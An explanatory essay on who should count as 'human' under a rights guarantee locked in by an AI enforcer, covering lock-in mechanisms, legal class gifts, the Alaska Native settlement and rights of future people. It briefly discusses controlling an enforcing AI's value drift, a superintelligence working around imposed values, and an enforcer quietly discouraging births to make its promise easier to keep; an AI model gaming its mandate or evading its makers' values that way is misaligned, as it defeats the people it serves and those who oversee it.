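# Who counts as a human rights-holder under a locked-in guarantee

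## What the guarantee is and why its definition of "human" matters

A locked-in guarantee is a promise of rights that its makers build into a powerful AI, or into an institution that AI enforces, so that later people cannot easily undo it. The idea comes up in discussions of superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. Whoever controls such a system might be able to keep a promise for a very long time, and people who expect to lose economic and political power to machines have reason to want one. Any such promise needs a beneficiary definition, which specifies who holds the rights. In ordinary speech, "every human" is clear enough, but it may not be once people can make, alter and run minds in new ways.

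Take a simple guarantee, which its makers fix on a certain day, the creation date: *every human shall have a decent standard of living and an equal vote*. Five claimants come before the enforcer, the AI or institution that carries the guarantee out:

- a child born fifty years after the creation date;
- an embryo that a fertility clinic froze before that date and still stores;
- a radically enhanced adult, whose abilities now lie far beyond the present human range;
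- an upload, a digital mind that engineers made by scanning a particular person's brain and running an emulation of it on a computer;
- a second copy of that upload, which somebody started from the same file an hour later.

The child did not exist when the makers fixed the guarantee. The embryo did, but people disagree about whether it is yet someone a guarantee can cover. The enhanced adult was clearly a beneficiary then but has since changed a great deal. The upload has a beneficiary's memories but not their body. The copy raises all the same problems as the upload, and if both count, one person's decision to upload has produced two votes and two incomes.

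### How AI could make a promise last

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the most detailed case that such a promise could hold. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and begins with storage. A text records little of what its writers thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never saw. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it is an emulated founder or an AI that spent a long time discussing edge cases with the founders. If machines hold many copies of the data and use the version that most copies share, the chance that random damage corrupts the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. Protecting a computation of *w* steps against errors increases the number of steps only to something proportional to *w* log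 *w*. If the copies are kept in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

Keeping the enforcer faithful is harder, since an AI's values may change as it learns about the world. Finnveden and colleagues propose that when a hard case arises, the institution start up a fresh copy of the original AI, brief it and ask for its judgment. Better still, it could start several copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and have them compare conclusions. To guard against outside threats, an institution with uncontested economic and military power could watch everyone who might build a rival. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that if most of the world's powers set up and armed such an institution, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. They claim only that this is feasible and don't predict that anyone will do it. They are also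 more confident about storage and defence than about keeping AI values fixed. They mention basic human rights among the things that might be worth making permanent.

The philosopher William MacAskill summarizes how a constitution could be locked in in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The ruling power trains an AGI to enforce the constitution and makes every military and police robot obey it. It stores copies of the AGI in several locations and periodically reloads the original to check that the working versions have not drifted. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's robots were loyal to it. Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) calls such enforcers "treaty bots". If rivals build the bot together,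 one of them may hide a flaw that the other lacks the skill to find, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled party design the bot and the more skilled one inspect it. Their examples of what such a system might enforce are tyrannical rule, minority rights and the renunciation of war, so the durability of an arrangement is not evidence that it is good.

Ordinary constitutions preserve values more loosely. The US Constitution has carried some of its founders' values through more than two centuries "in modified but recognisable form", as MacAskill puts it, in large part because later judges could reinterpret it and later generations could amend it. It did not prohibit denying the vote on the basis of sex until the Nineteenth Amendment was ratified in 1920. MacAskill compares reloading the original AGI to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to say what they meant, which would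 be an unattractive way to settle the claims of anyone they had left out.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that perfect enforcement by AI agents could obstruct legal reform, but it also expects that AI agents drafting and reasoning at superhuman speed could make legal rules much less stable. Someone would therefore have to design a guarantee deliberately to make it permanent. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies how the United States might promise not to use powerful AI to destroy rival states. It distinguishes promises that hold because breaking them would harm whoever made them from "foreclosure guarantees", which remove the option of breaking them or make it extremely difficult. The first kind weakens when the people in charge change or when there is more to gain from breaking the promise. A locked-in guarantee is meant to be the second kind.

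Some people doubt that such a guarantee could work. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue". *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that a superintelligence would work around values that people impose on it by force. Even if Hanson is right, a bad definition could do harm for roughly a billion years. The second objection is more serious, because if it is right, no wording will protect anybody. But makers who go ahead anyway must still define whom the guarantee covers.

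### Claims, duties and who can hold them

Giving someone a right under the guarantee means putting the enforcer under a duty. In the text reprinted as *Hohfeld on Rights*, the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1919) complained that lawyers used "right" for several different relations. He tied the strict sense of the word, for which he preferred the term "claim", to duty. If X has a right that Y stay off X's land, then Y has a duty toward X to stay off, and the right and the duty are the same relation described from X's side and from Y's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives the general definition that A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty *to A* to do it.

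A being is a rights-holder when someone owes it a duty. If B breaks a duty owed to A, B wrongs A in particular and, other things being equal, must apologise and compensate A. Duties of charity are not owed to anyone in particular. For example, an enforcer might house and supply an upload because the enforcer's makers gave it a general duty of benevolence. If the enforcer later stopped, it might act wrongly, but it would not violate any claim the upload had under the guarantee.

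Hohfeld's scheme also describes the lock exactly. A *power* is the ability to change someone's rights or duties, and a person has an *immunity* against anyone who lacks that power over them. A parliament that can repeal a pension has a power over the pensioner's claim. Under a locked-in guarantee, no parliament has that power, so each beneficiary has an immunity as well as a claim. The lock can also keep out people who fall outside the definition, since there may be nobody with the power to admit them. The guarantee's makers could rule out removals and still allow admissions.

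Philosophers disagree about what rights do for their holders, and the disagreement affects who can have rights. According to the will theory, a right gives its holder control over another's duty, including the power to waive it. For example, someone who receives a promise has a right because they can release the person who made it. On this theory, infants and comatose adults have no rights because they cannot exercise that control. The theory also rules out unwaivable rights, so a guarantee whose beneficiaries could never release the enforcer would confer no rights on anyone. According to the interest theory, rights serve their holders' interests, so a baby can have a right not to be tortured, and there can be rights that nobody can waive.

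The interest theory of rights also has problems. You may have a strong interest in the lottery paying out on your spouse's winning ticket, but you have no right to the payout. A judge has a right to pass sentence, but none of the judge's own interests could justify that right.

The two theories give different results for the five claimants. The enhanced adult, a competent upload and the second copy easily satisfy the will theory, but the child does not until it grows up, and the frozen embryo does not. On the interest theory, the child qualifies at birth. The embryo qualifies only if it already has interests, and the digital minds only if things can go well or badly for them. Bostrom and Shulman think things can, because in their view a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. A drafter need not pick one theory for the whole guarantee. Some philosophers combine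 the two, and others deny that all rights have a single function.

The example guarantee combines two different sorts of right. A decent standard of living is a claim to be provided for, which philosophers call a positive right. A vote is largely a power, because voters use it to choose the people who make the rules. Infants qualify for the first but not the second, since adults owe them food and care but don't let them vote. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill extends the distinction to AI, separating welfare rights, such as a right not to suffer, from economic rights, such as owning oneself and earning wages, and from political rights. He notes that discussion so far has concentrated on welfare. If a guarantee uses a single definition of "human" for every right, it can't grant a being one of these rights without the others.

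### Mattering morally and being covered

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal whose suffering we have reason to avoid for the animal's sake, whatever the consequences for others. Many philosophers add a highest grade, full moral status, which brings a very strong presumption against killing the being or experimenting on it, and on some accounts strong reasons to aid it and treat it fairly. Most people grant full status to all conscious humans from infancy onward, but they disagree about fetuses and frozen embryos.

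Being covered by a guarantee is different from having moral status. A dog has moral status but is not a party to the example guarantee, and the same might be true of an AI that does not copy anyone's brain. Rights can also come from sources other than status. A child has a claim on its parents that it does not have on strangers, even though its status is the same in both cases. A promise is another such source. When the makers name a class of beneficiaries, they create claims for its members without declaring that everyone else is worth less.

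Some philosophers would also treat all human beings *as if* they had full moral status, even if some lack it, because society needs a criterion that is simple, stable and hard to misread. They argue that if people may set their own threshold of mental capacity, somebody will set it too high, and vulnerable people who do have full status will suffer. This is a serious reason to keep a plain word like "human" in a text that an AI will apply for a very long time. But the argument was developed for a world in which "human" picked out a stable group, and that would no longer be true in a world with uploads.

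Equal moral status does not settle whether to treat two beings the same way, either. Bostrom and Shulman defend a principle of substrate non-discrimination, on which two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functions and conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of. Yet they also think that society might have overriding practical reasons to limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies. The upload's second copy could therefore have the same moral status as the upload but no vote of its own.

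### Two ways to get the definition wrong

A definition of the beneficiaries can leave out someone it should cover. People have wrongly excluded foreigners, racial minorities, women and disabled people throughout history, and MacAskill expects them to do the same to digital beings. He predicts that the companies that build AIs will train them not to speak up for themselves, so that the companies can keep owning them and keep the proceeds of their work.

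The opposite mistake is to admit claimants who dilute the guarantee or capture it. Welfare shares shrink if the number of claimants grows faster than the resources. For this reason Bostrom and Shulman, who would also like everybody to have a minimum share of the world's wealth, say that a universal safety net would soon require rules on the reproduction of digital minds. Votes are more vulnerable, since extra wealth cannot make up for a lost majority. Suppose eight billion people have one vote each, and one of them uploads and starts eight billion copies who can all vote. About half the electorate now shares that person's opinions. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either regulate their creation or modify the rule of one person, one vote.

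Reducing the risk of wrongful exclusion tends to increase the risk of capture, and vice versa. A narrow, biological reading of "human" keeps out the eight billion copies, but also the single upload who only wanted to go on living. Wrongful exclusion harms those left out, who have no vote to correct it, while capture can ruin the guarantee for everyone it covers.

Permanence makes both mistakes worse because they last longer. If people have a chance *p* each year of noticing and correcting a mistake, it lasts 1/*p* years on average, which is fifty years when *p* is 2 per cent and a million years when *p* is one in a million. A lock is designed to make *p* small, and it might also stop people from noticing the mistake. Finnveden and colleagues observe that an institution sufficiently afraid of drift could keep its values stable by preventing philosophical progress. People would need that progress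 to discover that the definition was wrong.

There is good reason to expect such discoveries. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill remarks that every generation has had people who were sure they knew what a perfect society looked like, and whose errors were obvious to their descendants. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, especially choices that could remove the wish to reverse them. MacAskill would have major new laws expire unless people renew them.

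The case for permanence is still strong. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if events move at digital speed, and wars and expropriations stay as common relative to that pace as they have been historically, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in an ordinary lifetime. A guarantee that the next regime could cancel would offer little protection in such a world. Finnveden and colleagues add that some stability may be necessary to stop worse values from becoming permanent later.

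So the makers may have good reasons to fix the guarantee before they know what "human" should mean. MacAskill lists as unresolved whether society should treat uploads like human beings or like other digital beings, and he says he has no good answers about how humans and digital beings should live together. An enforcer would need an answer as soon as the first upload applied. If it read "human" as a biological term, a person who uploaded to escape a fatal illness would lose both the income and the vote. If it counted every running emulation of a human brain, each additional copy of a person could also claim both.

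## Ways to define the protected class

The example guarantee promises a decent standard of living and a vote to "every human", but it does not say *when* a being has to be human in order to qualify. On the dated reading, the guarantee protects everyone who is human on the creation date, from then on. On the open reading, it protects, at each later time, everyone who is human at that time. Let *t*₀ be the creation date, let *H*(*x*, *t*) mean that *x* is human at time *t*, and let *P*(*x*, *t*) mean that the guarantee protects *x* at *t*. Then:

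- dated reading: ∀*x* ∀*t* ≥ *t*₀: *P*(*x*, *t*) ↔ *H*(*x*, *t*₀)
- open reading: ∀*x* ∀*t* ≥ *t*₀: *P*(*x*, *t*) ↔ *H*(*x*, *t*)

The child born fifty years later did not exist at *t*₀, so the dated reading leaves it out and the open reading lets it in. The enhanced adult has the opposite problem. They were human at *t*₀, so the dated reading protects them whatever they turn into, but under the open reading they lose everything if the enforcer decides that they have stopped being human. A drafter who wants to protect both can combine the readings and cover anyone who has been human at any time since the creation date:

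- combined: ∀*x* ∀*t* ≥ *t*₀: *P*(*x*, *t*) ↔ ∃*s* (*t*₀ ≤ *s* ≤ *t* and *H*(*x*, *s*))

The dated class, which includes only people alive on the creation date, can only shrink. At present lifespans it would be empty after about 120 years, so an enforcer built to last a million years would have nobody to serve for nearly all of that time. If medicine abolishes ageing, the members of the class could instead become a permanent aristocracy. Both possibilities are reasons to prefer the open or the combined wording, regardless of whether people who do not yet exist can hold rights.

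None of these formulas defines *H*. They also work only if the enforcer can tell when it is dealing with the same *x*, and people dispute whether an upload is the same *x* as the person it was made from.

### Named people and fixed dates

The makers could avoid defining *H* by listing everybody by name. Each entry would need something to tie it to a particular body, such as a DNA profile, and the enforcer would check a claimant against the list. The list would exclude anyone the compilers missed and everyone born later.

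A dated class identifies rights-holders by description rather than by name. The enforcer checks whether the claimant existed and was human on a set date. Someone officials overlooked can still come forward with proof. The guarantee's makers must define "human" as of that date, but not for the future.

The law of wills distinguishes between naming people and describing them. *Class Gifts under the Restatement (Third) of Property* (Waggoner, 2007) gives roughly this example. A woman with three children, A, B and C, makes a will leaving $100,000. She then has two more, D and E, and A dies childless before she does. If the will says "to my children", American law presumes that she meant a group whose membership could change, so B, C, D and E receive $25,000 each. If it says "to my three children, A, B and C", the law presumes that she meant those individuals. B and C then receive a third each,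 D and E receive nothing under the will, and A's third goes to whoever inherits the rest of the estate. A will can also limit a group to people alive on a particular date. According to the law firm Hull & Hull (2018), a gift to "all my grandchildren now living" includes only those alive when the grandparent signs.

An executor cannot calculate each member's equal share of a gift to a class while the class may still grow. Courts therefore apply the rule of convenience, which closes the class as soon as one member becomes entitled to a share. All About Estates' *Growing Families, Closed Classes* describes a man who left property to his cousin's children. Three of them were alive when he died, so the class closed at his death and did not include a fourth child born several years later. Hull & Hull add that the class also closes at the giver's death when the gift is a fixed sum to each member,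 such as $1,000.

The reason for closing a class applies to only part of the guarantee. An enforcer that pays a yearly income can recount the beneficiaries each year. But if the makers permanently divide a fixed stock, such as land or shares in the companies that own the AI, they face the same problem as an executor dividing an estate, and anyone who joins the class later will get nothing unless the makers hold some of the stock back.

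The law also includes some children born after the class closes. A child in the womb when the class closes counts as alive then if it is later born alive. The Maine Legislature's *Class gifts construed to accord with intestate succession; exceptions* requires it to live for 120 hours after birth. Frozen sperm and embryos complicate this, because a parent may have been dead for years before the pregnancy begins. Waggoner discusses a soldier who banks sperm before going to war and dies there, and whose widow later has his child. The draft restatement of American property law that Waggoner describes would treat the child as alive at the father's death if it was born within a reasonable time. In Maine, if the class closes at the parent's death, the pregnancy must begin within 36 months of the death or the child must be born within 45 months of it.

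Without such a rule, a court has to decide new cases by interpreting an old word. In *Astrue v. Capato* (2012), a US Supreme Court case, Karen Capato had given birth to twins eighteen months after her husband died of cancer. She had conceived them with his frozen sperm, and she claimed the Social Security benefits that go to a dead worker's children. Congress created those benefits in 1939, and the statute's definition of "child" is circular: it includes "the child or legally adopted child" of the worker, among others. Another provision tells the agency to apply the inheritance law of the worker's home state, which was Florida. Florida does not let a child conceived after a parent's death inherit if there is no will, so the Court unanimously sided with the agency, which had refused the claim. In *Supreme Court Rules No Survivor Benefits for Frozen Sperm Twins*, Burns (2012) notes that a state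 could make such children eligible, and that no justice at the hearing seemed keen to explore how benefits should keep up with reproductive technology.

Nobody disputed the twins' biology, but their claim failed because of where their father had lived. The case shows that an everyday word may not settle a situation its drafters never imagined. It also shows a weakness in borrowing definitions, because if the guarantee takes its meaning of "human" from another body of law, whoever can change that law can change whom the guarantee protects.

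### A dated class in practice: Alaska

In 1971 the US Congress applied a dated class to a whole population. Oil companies wanted a pipeline across Alaska, and Congress first had to settle the land claims of the state's Indigenous peoples. According to Blair's *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations* (2016), the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act extinguished those claims in return for $962.5 million and 44 million acres, which went to new regional and village corporations. Each eligible person received 100 shares in a regional corporation, and village residents received another 100 in a village corporation. To be eligible, a person had to be alive on December 18, 1971, the day the Act became law, be a US citizen, have either at least one-quarter Alaska Native ancestry or recognition from a Native village, and apply by a deadline.

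The roll missed people from the start. In 1970, 141 of Alaska's 287 village communities had no satisfactory telecommunications link. Many Alaska Natives spoke little or no English, and some were away in the armed forces during the Vietnam War. The larger complaint came from families whose younger children had no shares. In 1988 Congress allowed each corporation to issue new shares to Natives born after the cutoff and to eligible people who had missed enrolment. By then, some descendants had less than one-quarter Native ancestry because of marriage outside the group, so in 1992 Congress allowed corporations to admit them too.

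Congress left the decision to the existing shareholders. By 2021, only about a dozen of the roughly 200 regional and village corporations had issued shares to people born after the cutoff (Anchorage Daily News, 2021). In Bristol Bay Native Corporation's shareholder polls, support for opening enrolment rose from 27 per cent in 1984 to 47 per cent in 1994, 69 per cent in 2014 and 72 per cent in 2024 (Bristol Bay Native Corporation, 2024). The main worry was that new shares would dilute dividends and votes. In October 2025 the shareholders voted to admit descendants, with about 86 per cent in favour (KDLG, *Bristol Bay Native Corporation opens enrollment to descendants*, 2025). Bering Straits Native Corporation's *2025 Annual Meeting Election Results* (2025) records a similar decision on the same day. At least eight of the twelve regional corporations have now opened their rolls.

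The terms at Bristol Bay show that the existing shareholders feared being outvoted by new ones. The corporation began with about 5,500 holders of 100 shares each, about 550,000 shares in total. Gifts and inheritance have since spread those shares among about 12,000 people. Roughly 12,000 descendants may now qualify for new shares. If each of them received 100, together they would hold about 69 per cent of the stock, enough to outvote everyone else. The corporation is giving them 20 each, or about 30 per cent in total, and those shares return to the corporation when the holder dies.

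Repairing the definition in stages also left some descendants out. Shareholders of Sealaska, another regional corporation, voted in June 2022 to drop the one-quarter requirement for descendants. But the amended Act covers only descendants born after the cutoff. If two siblings each have one-eighth Native ancestry, the one born in 1972 can receive new shares and the one born in 1970 cannot. Sealaska's *An Update for Ineligible Descendants* says that only another amendment by Congress could fix this, and that one is highly unlikely.

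The comparison with a locked-in guarantee is imperfect. The Act settled a legal claim, which was a reason to pay only the claimants who were then alive, but that reason doesn't apply to a promise of welfare to all humans. Alaska also had a legislature that could change the definition and a way for excluded people to inherit shares, both of which a locked-in guarantee might lack. Even with these advantages, the first amendment to the definition took more than sixteen years, and Bristol Bay took almost another thirty-eight to use it.

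### Adding a descent rule

A descent rule admits the later generations in advance, without anyone's vote. If *M*(*x*) means that *x* is a member, the rule is:

- *M*(*x*) ↔ *H*(*x*, *t*₀) or ∃*y* (*y* is a parent of *x* and *M*(*y*))

Everyone human on the creation date is a member, and so is any child whom two people conceive afterwards, along with that child's children. Later generations remain members however far they drift from present-day humans, because membership doesn't depend on a person's traits. The enforcer needs only a test of parentage, so all the difficulty is in defining "parent".

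One question is how many member parents a child needs to qualify. Suppose a laboratory makes an embryo with half its genome from a living woman and half from a computer's design. The formula above admits the resulting child, because one parent is enough. It would also admit that child's offspring by a wholly artificial partner, and after ten such generations the human share of the ancestry would be 1 in 1,024. A rule that requires two member parents prevents this from the first generation, but it also excludes an otherwise ordinary child with one artificial parent. A minimum fraction, like Alaska's one-quarter, is less strict than the two-parent rule but still has to exclude some generation of a mixed family. Most people of non-African descent already have mixed ancestry, since they carry a small amount of Neanderthal DNA.

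Gametes grown from stem cells create a different problem for the rule. Researchers have already bred mice from eggs made from such cells. If the method works in people, a skin cell could supply an egg or a sperm, and someone could become a parent without knowing it. A laboratory could also breed several generations of embryos in a dish, so that a child's genetic parents were embryos that were never born. If membership begins at birth, those parents were never members, and the rule excludes the child even though its human ancestry is unbroken. The rule could also exclude the frozen embryo among the five claimants if both its genetic parents died before the creation date. The drafter can fix both problems by writing "descended from any human" instead of "child of a member".

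Defining parentage by law rather than genetics invites manipulation. Waggoner cites a 1983 Iowa case in which a 58-year-old woman adopted her 44-year-old friend to make the friend the sole beneficiary of a trust set up by the woman's mother. The court refused to count the friend as family. Under the draft restatement, an adopted person would generally qualify for a gift made by someone other than the adoptive parent only if the adoption, or a real parental relationship, began in childhood. An enforcer that accepted every legal adoption would let each member of the protected class admit as many outsiders as they liked.

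In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described future machines as humanity's descendants because people build them and they carry human culture forward. AIs do learn from human writing, much as children learn from adults. But if making and teaching someone makes you a parent, a company that builds a billion AIs becomes the parent of a billion voters. To avoid that, a drafter must write "genetic parent" or something similar.

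The descent rule would exclude a person grown from a fully synthetic genome, who might have no genetic parents yet be indistinguishable from the neighbours. Bostrom and Shulman pair their principle of substrate non-discrimination with one for ontogeny, which holds that if two beings differ only in how they came into existence, they have the same moral status. On this principle, the rule would exclude that person for a reason irrelevant to moral status.

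### Biological species

The most natural definition of a human is a living organism of the species *Homo sapiens*. The enforcer would test a biological sample, which gives a clear answer for anyone alive today. The definition needs the words "living organism" because cultured skin cells also have human DNA.

A theory of meaning seems to make this definition robust. In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that certain words, now known as natural-kind terms, get their meaning from samples. People called the stuff in rivers "water" long before they knew any chemistry. According to Kripke and Putnam, the word already referred to whatever had the same underlying nature as that stuff, which turned out to be H₂O. Putnam imagined a planet where a liquid that looks and tastes like water has a different formula, and he concluded that this liquid is not water. Both treated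 the names of animal species the same way.

If "human" works like this, the people alive on the creation date are the samples, and the word covers whatever shares their underlying nature. The founders need not know what that nature is, because the enforcer can find out. Their prejudices would not change what the word covers, so a founder who thought some group was less than human would be mistaken.

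But there may be no such nature. The philosopher of biology David Hull argued in "On Human Nature" (1986) that evolution leaves no room for one. Species evolve because their members vary. For any trait that might define humans, such as language, some humans lack it or some other species could come to have it. Even if a trait were universal among humans and unique to them, later evolution could change that. For Hull, a species is a lineage, like one branch of a family tree, and an organism belongs to it because of its place in that lineage, not its traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* likewise counts Darwin's introduction of history into biological kinds among the developments that undermined the traditional idea of a human essence. People still expect to find such an essence, but this is little evidence that it exists. As *Dehumanization, Essentialism, and Moral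 Psychology* notes, we assume that natural kinds have hidden essences without having a definite idea of what they are.

Some philosophers still defend the idea of human nature. *Human Nature* (Ramsey 2023) considers ways of understanding it without an essence, and Edouard Machery identifies it with the properties that humans tend to have as a result of their evolution. But an account of this kind describes what humans are typically like. Applying it requires already knowing who the humans are, so it cannot serve as a test of membership. A few philosophers, notably Michael Devitt, still defend intrinsic essences for species. Others reply that the essence of a species is its ancestry. If they or Hull are right, the species definition becomes a descent rule.

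A definition based on lineage is also vague, because species change gradually. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, and there was no first human whose parents belonged to another species. A guarantee that lasts a million years would run for more than three times as long as the species has existed so far, and the enforcer might eventually have to decide which descendants still count as human.

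The upload raises a further problem because the samples don't determine which kind the makers had in mind. Every sample human is a member of *Homo sapiens*, but also a primate and a thinking being. If the makers meant the kind of organism, the upload is excluded, just as Putnam's other liquid is not water. If they meant the kind of mind, the definition is no longer about species, and the upload may well be included.

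### Mental capacities

A definition could be based on mental abilities and cover any being that can, for example, reason, plan and think of itself as lasting through time. The enforcer would test whether the claimant has these abilities. This definition treats the upload and the enhanced adult fairly, and it also works for people who have no parents.

The standard objection is that newborn babies can do none of those things, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities never will. A guarantee to "all humans" that left them out would fail the people who need it most. Requiring only the ability to feel pleasure and pain would include the babies and nearly all the disabled people, but it would also include dogs and pigs, so the class would no longer be limited to humans. Sufficiently capable AIs may also qualify, whichever ability is required.

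Bostrom and Shulman describe two replies. Mary Anne Warren held that certain capacities are enough for moral status but not necessary for it, because a being can also gain status from its relationships with others. So on her view babies, and even pets, count for more than their own capacities would warrant. Shelly Kagan held that status also depends on what a being could become or could have been. On his view a baby has a higher status because of its potential, and a severely disabled human ranks above an animal with similar abilities because the process that produced that human came close to producing someone with typical human faculties.

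Neither reply is easy to turn into a rule that an enforcer could apply. Warren's makes protection depend on other people's ties, which could leave an abandoned child unprotected. Kagan's requires a judgment about how close is close enough. Bostrom and Shulman themselves warn that potential cannot just mean that some technology could bring about the change, because a technology for turning boulders into superintelligences would not give every boulder that potential. Kagan's account was also meant to explain degrees of moral status, but a guarantee either covers someone or doesn't. A drafter would probably cover babies and disabled people by descent or species and keep the capacities test as an additional way to qualify.

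### Acceptance by existing members

The makers could also let existing members of the protected class decide who else belongs. The enforcer would then only have to check that their decision, such as a vote or an entry in a register, was genuine. The Alaska settlement had a rule of this sort. A citizen without proof of one-quarter Native ancestry still qualified if a Native village or group they claimed to belong to regarded them as Native, and if some village or group had regarded their mother or father as Native too. Villagers knew their own families, so a village's word could stand in for missing records.

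Acceptance can handle cases that nobody foresaw, but it may handle them badly, because existing members have a reason to keep out newcomers who would dilute their votes and income. At Bristol Bay the outsiders were the shareholders' own children and grandchildren, and only 27 per cent of those polled in 1984 wanted to let them in. Strangers or uploads could expect less sympathy. A faction that wins one vote on admissions can also bring in supporters who will back it in the next. Acceptance also requires another method for naming the first members.

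### Is "human" the wrong category?

The philosopher Peter Singer would object to most of these definitions. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), he argued that favoring the interests of one's own species just because it is one's own is a prejudice, *speciesism*, comparable to racism and sexism. In his view, equal suffering matters equally, whatever the species. Defenders of a special human status usually point to reason or language. Singer replies that no such ability is found in all humans, including babies and severely disabled people, and absent from all other animals. His objection also applies to a guarantee that protects a human brain in a skull but not an equally sensitive mind on a computer.

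Some philosophers deny the analogy. Bernard Williams, for example, defended a loyalty to fellow humans that doesn't depend on any special human ability. A more modest reply is to accept Singer's whole argument about moral status, since a promise to humans need not rank anyone else below them. "Every human shall have a vote" means that if *x* is human, *x* has a vote, which leaves open whether nonhumans have one too. The formulas at the start of this section used "if and only if" to define whom one guarantee covers, and other laws can protect those it leaves out. The makers could write this into the text, much as the Ninth Amendment to the US Constitution says that listing some rights does not deny others.

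The modest reply works better for welfare than for power. A guaranteed income for humans leaves room for one for others as long as there is enough wealth to pay for both. But if only humans can vote, and no later law can change that, every other being depends on human goodwill for as long as the guarantee lasts. A guarantee that gives humans priority whenever resources run short has a similar effect. Anyone who takes Singer's objection seriously should therefore worry more about limiting the vote to humans than about limiting the promise of a decent living to them.

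The table applies each definition literally to the five claimants. The last three rows use the open reading, and the descent row counts only genetic parents.

| Definition | Child born 50 years later | Frozen embryo | Enhanced adult | Upload | Second copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of names | No | No, unless listed | Yes | Only if it is the person listed | Only if it is the person listed |
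| Dated class | No | Only if it was already human on the date | Yes | Only if it is the person scanned | Only if it is the person scanned |
| Dated class with descent rule | Yes | Yes once born, if a genetic parent was a member | Yes | Only if it is the person scanned | Only if it is the person scanned |
| Biological species | Yes | Yes, if an embryo is already a human organism | Only while still *Homo sapiens* | No | No |
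| Mental capacities | Not at birth; yes once the capacities develop | No | Yes | Yes, if it has the capacities | Yes, if it has the capacities |
| Acceptance by members | If members accept it | If members accept it | Yes, unless members can expel | If members accept it | If members accept it |

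## People born after the guarantee is made

Both the open class and the descent rule cover the child born fifty years after the creation date. Some philosophers would object that nobody can give a right to a person who does not exist. The objection matters because the enforcer might spend the whole fund during those fifty years on people already alive, leaving nothing for the child. If the child's right puts no duty on anyone before the birth, that spending wronged nobody. After the birth, the enforcer can say it has no duty to pay out money it no longer has.

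### Rights before existence

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg made a classic case for the rights of future people in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974). He argued that the beings who can have rights are those who have, or can have, interests. Custodians may have a duty to maintain the Taj Mahal, but they do not owe that duty to the building, which has no wishes or aims and so no good of its own. Someone who manages money left to a dog, however, is acting for the dog's sake, because a dog does have a good of its own.

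The words "can have" include the unborn. Besides the inheritance rules for a child in the womb, Feinberg pointed to a child's right to sue over an injury negligently caused before birth. In both cases the law protects an interest that will exist later. Feinberg thought the same reasoning covered people living five centuries from now. We don't know who they will be, but we know they will need fertile soil and fresh air. He compared them to human figures seen in the distance, whom we have a duty not to bomb even if we can't tell who they are or how many there are.

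Feinberg called these rights contingent, because they depend on the person coming into existence. He saw no reason to think anyone has a right to come into existence. If all humans freely agreed to stop having children, he wrote, the end of the species would be a tragedy, but it would violate nobody's rights.

"Every human shall have a decent standard of living" is easier to fulfil when there are fewer humans, and trivially true when there are none. An enforcer could therefore make its task easier by quietly discouraging births, and on Feinberg's account this would break no duty to the people who are never born as a result. It might wrong living people who want children, so the makers would need to write the guarantee to protect living people's freedom to have them.

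The economist Wilfred Beckerman and the philosopher Joanna Pasek denied in 2001 that unborn people have rights. Their main argument, which Griffith quotes in *The Rights of Future Persons and the Ontology of Time*, rests on the present tense of the verb "to have": "Unborn people simply cannot have anything." They imagine someone who plants a bomb timed to go off in two hundred years. The bomb will harm many people, but in their view it does not violate the victims' rights, because they had none when the bomber planted it.

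Their other argument is that nobody can have a right to something that is impossible to provide. If Billy destroys Tommy's toy, Tommy may have a right to compensation, but not to that toy. Likewise, people born after the oil has run out cannot have a right to oil. Beckerman and Pasek still think we should consider how our actions will affect later people, but they deny that later people have a right to this.

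The Belgian philosopher Axel Gosseries answered the argument about existence in *On Future Generations' Future Rights* (2008). He distinguished two assumptions, which Truccone-Borgogno (2022), in *The supersession thesis, climate change, and the rights of future people*, sets out:

- a person has rights only while that person exists;
- a duty exists only if the matching right already exists.

Suppose someone plants a bomb that will kill people who are not yet born. Gosseries argues that the victims have no rights today but will have a right not to be blown up, and that this future right is enough to put the bomber under a duty now. Other philosophers say that the victims' rights already exist, but they also conclude that the bomber must not plant the bomb.

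Griffith also separates the date of a right from the date of its duty, but supports this with eternalism, the theory that past, present and future things are equally real. On this theory, a person two centuries away exists at her date much as a foreigner exists in another place. Griffith uses the separation to answer the argument about the toy. Whether someone can satisfy a right depends on what is possible when they have the duty. Billy can no longer give the toy back, but people alive today can still leave some oil in the ground.

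The makers of a guarantee don't need to rely on eternalism, which is disputed. Beckerman and Pasek accept that interests people will have in the future can create duties today, and it is hard to see why rights people will have could not.

A locked-in guarantee also avoids part of the problem. In the usual debate, the people with the duty die before the people with the right are born. But the enforcer would still be running in fifty years, when it and the child both exist, and even Beckerman and Pasek could agree that the child has a claim on it. The remaining question is how the enforcer should act before the birth. The makers can settle that in the text by forbidding it from ever spending so much that it could not keep the promise to the people it expects to be born.

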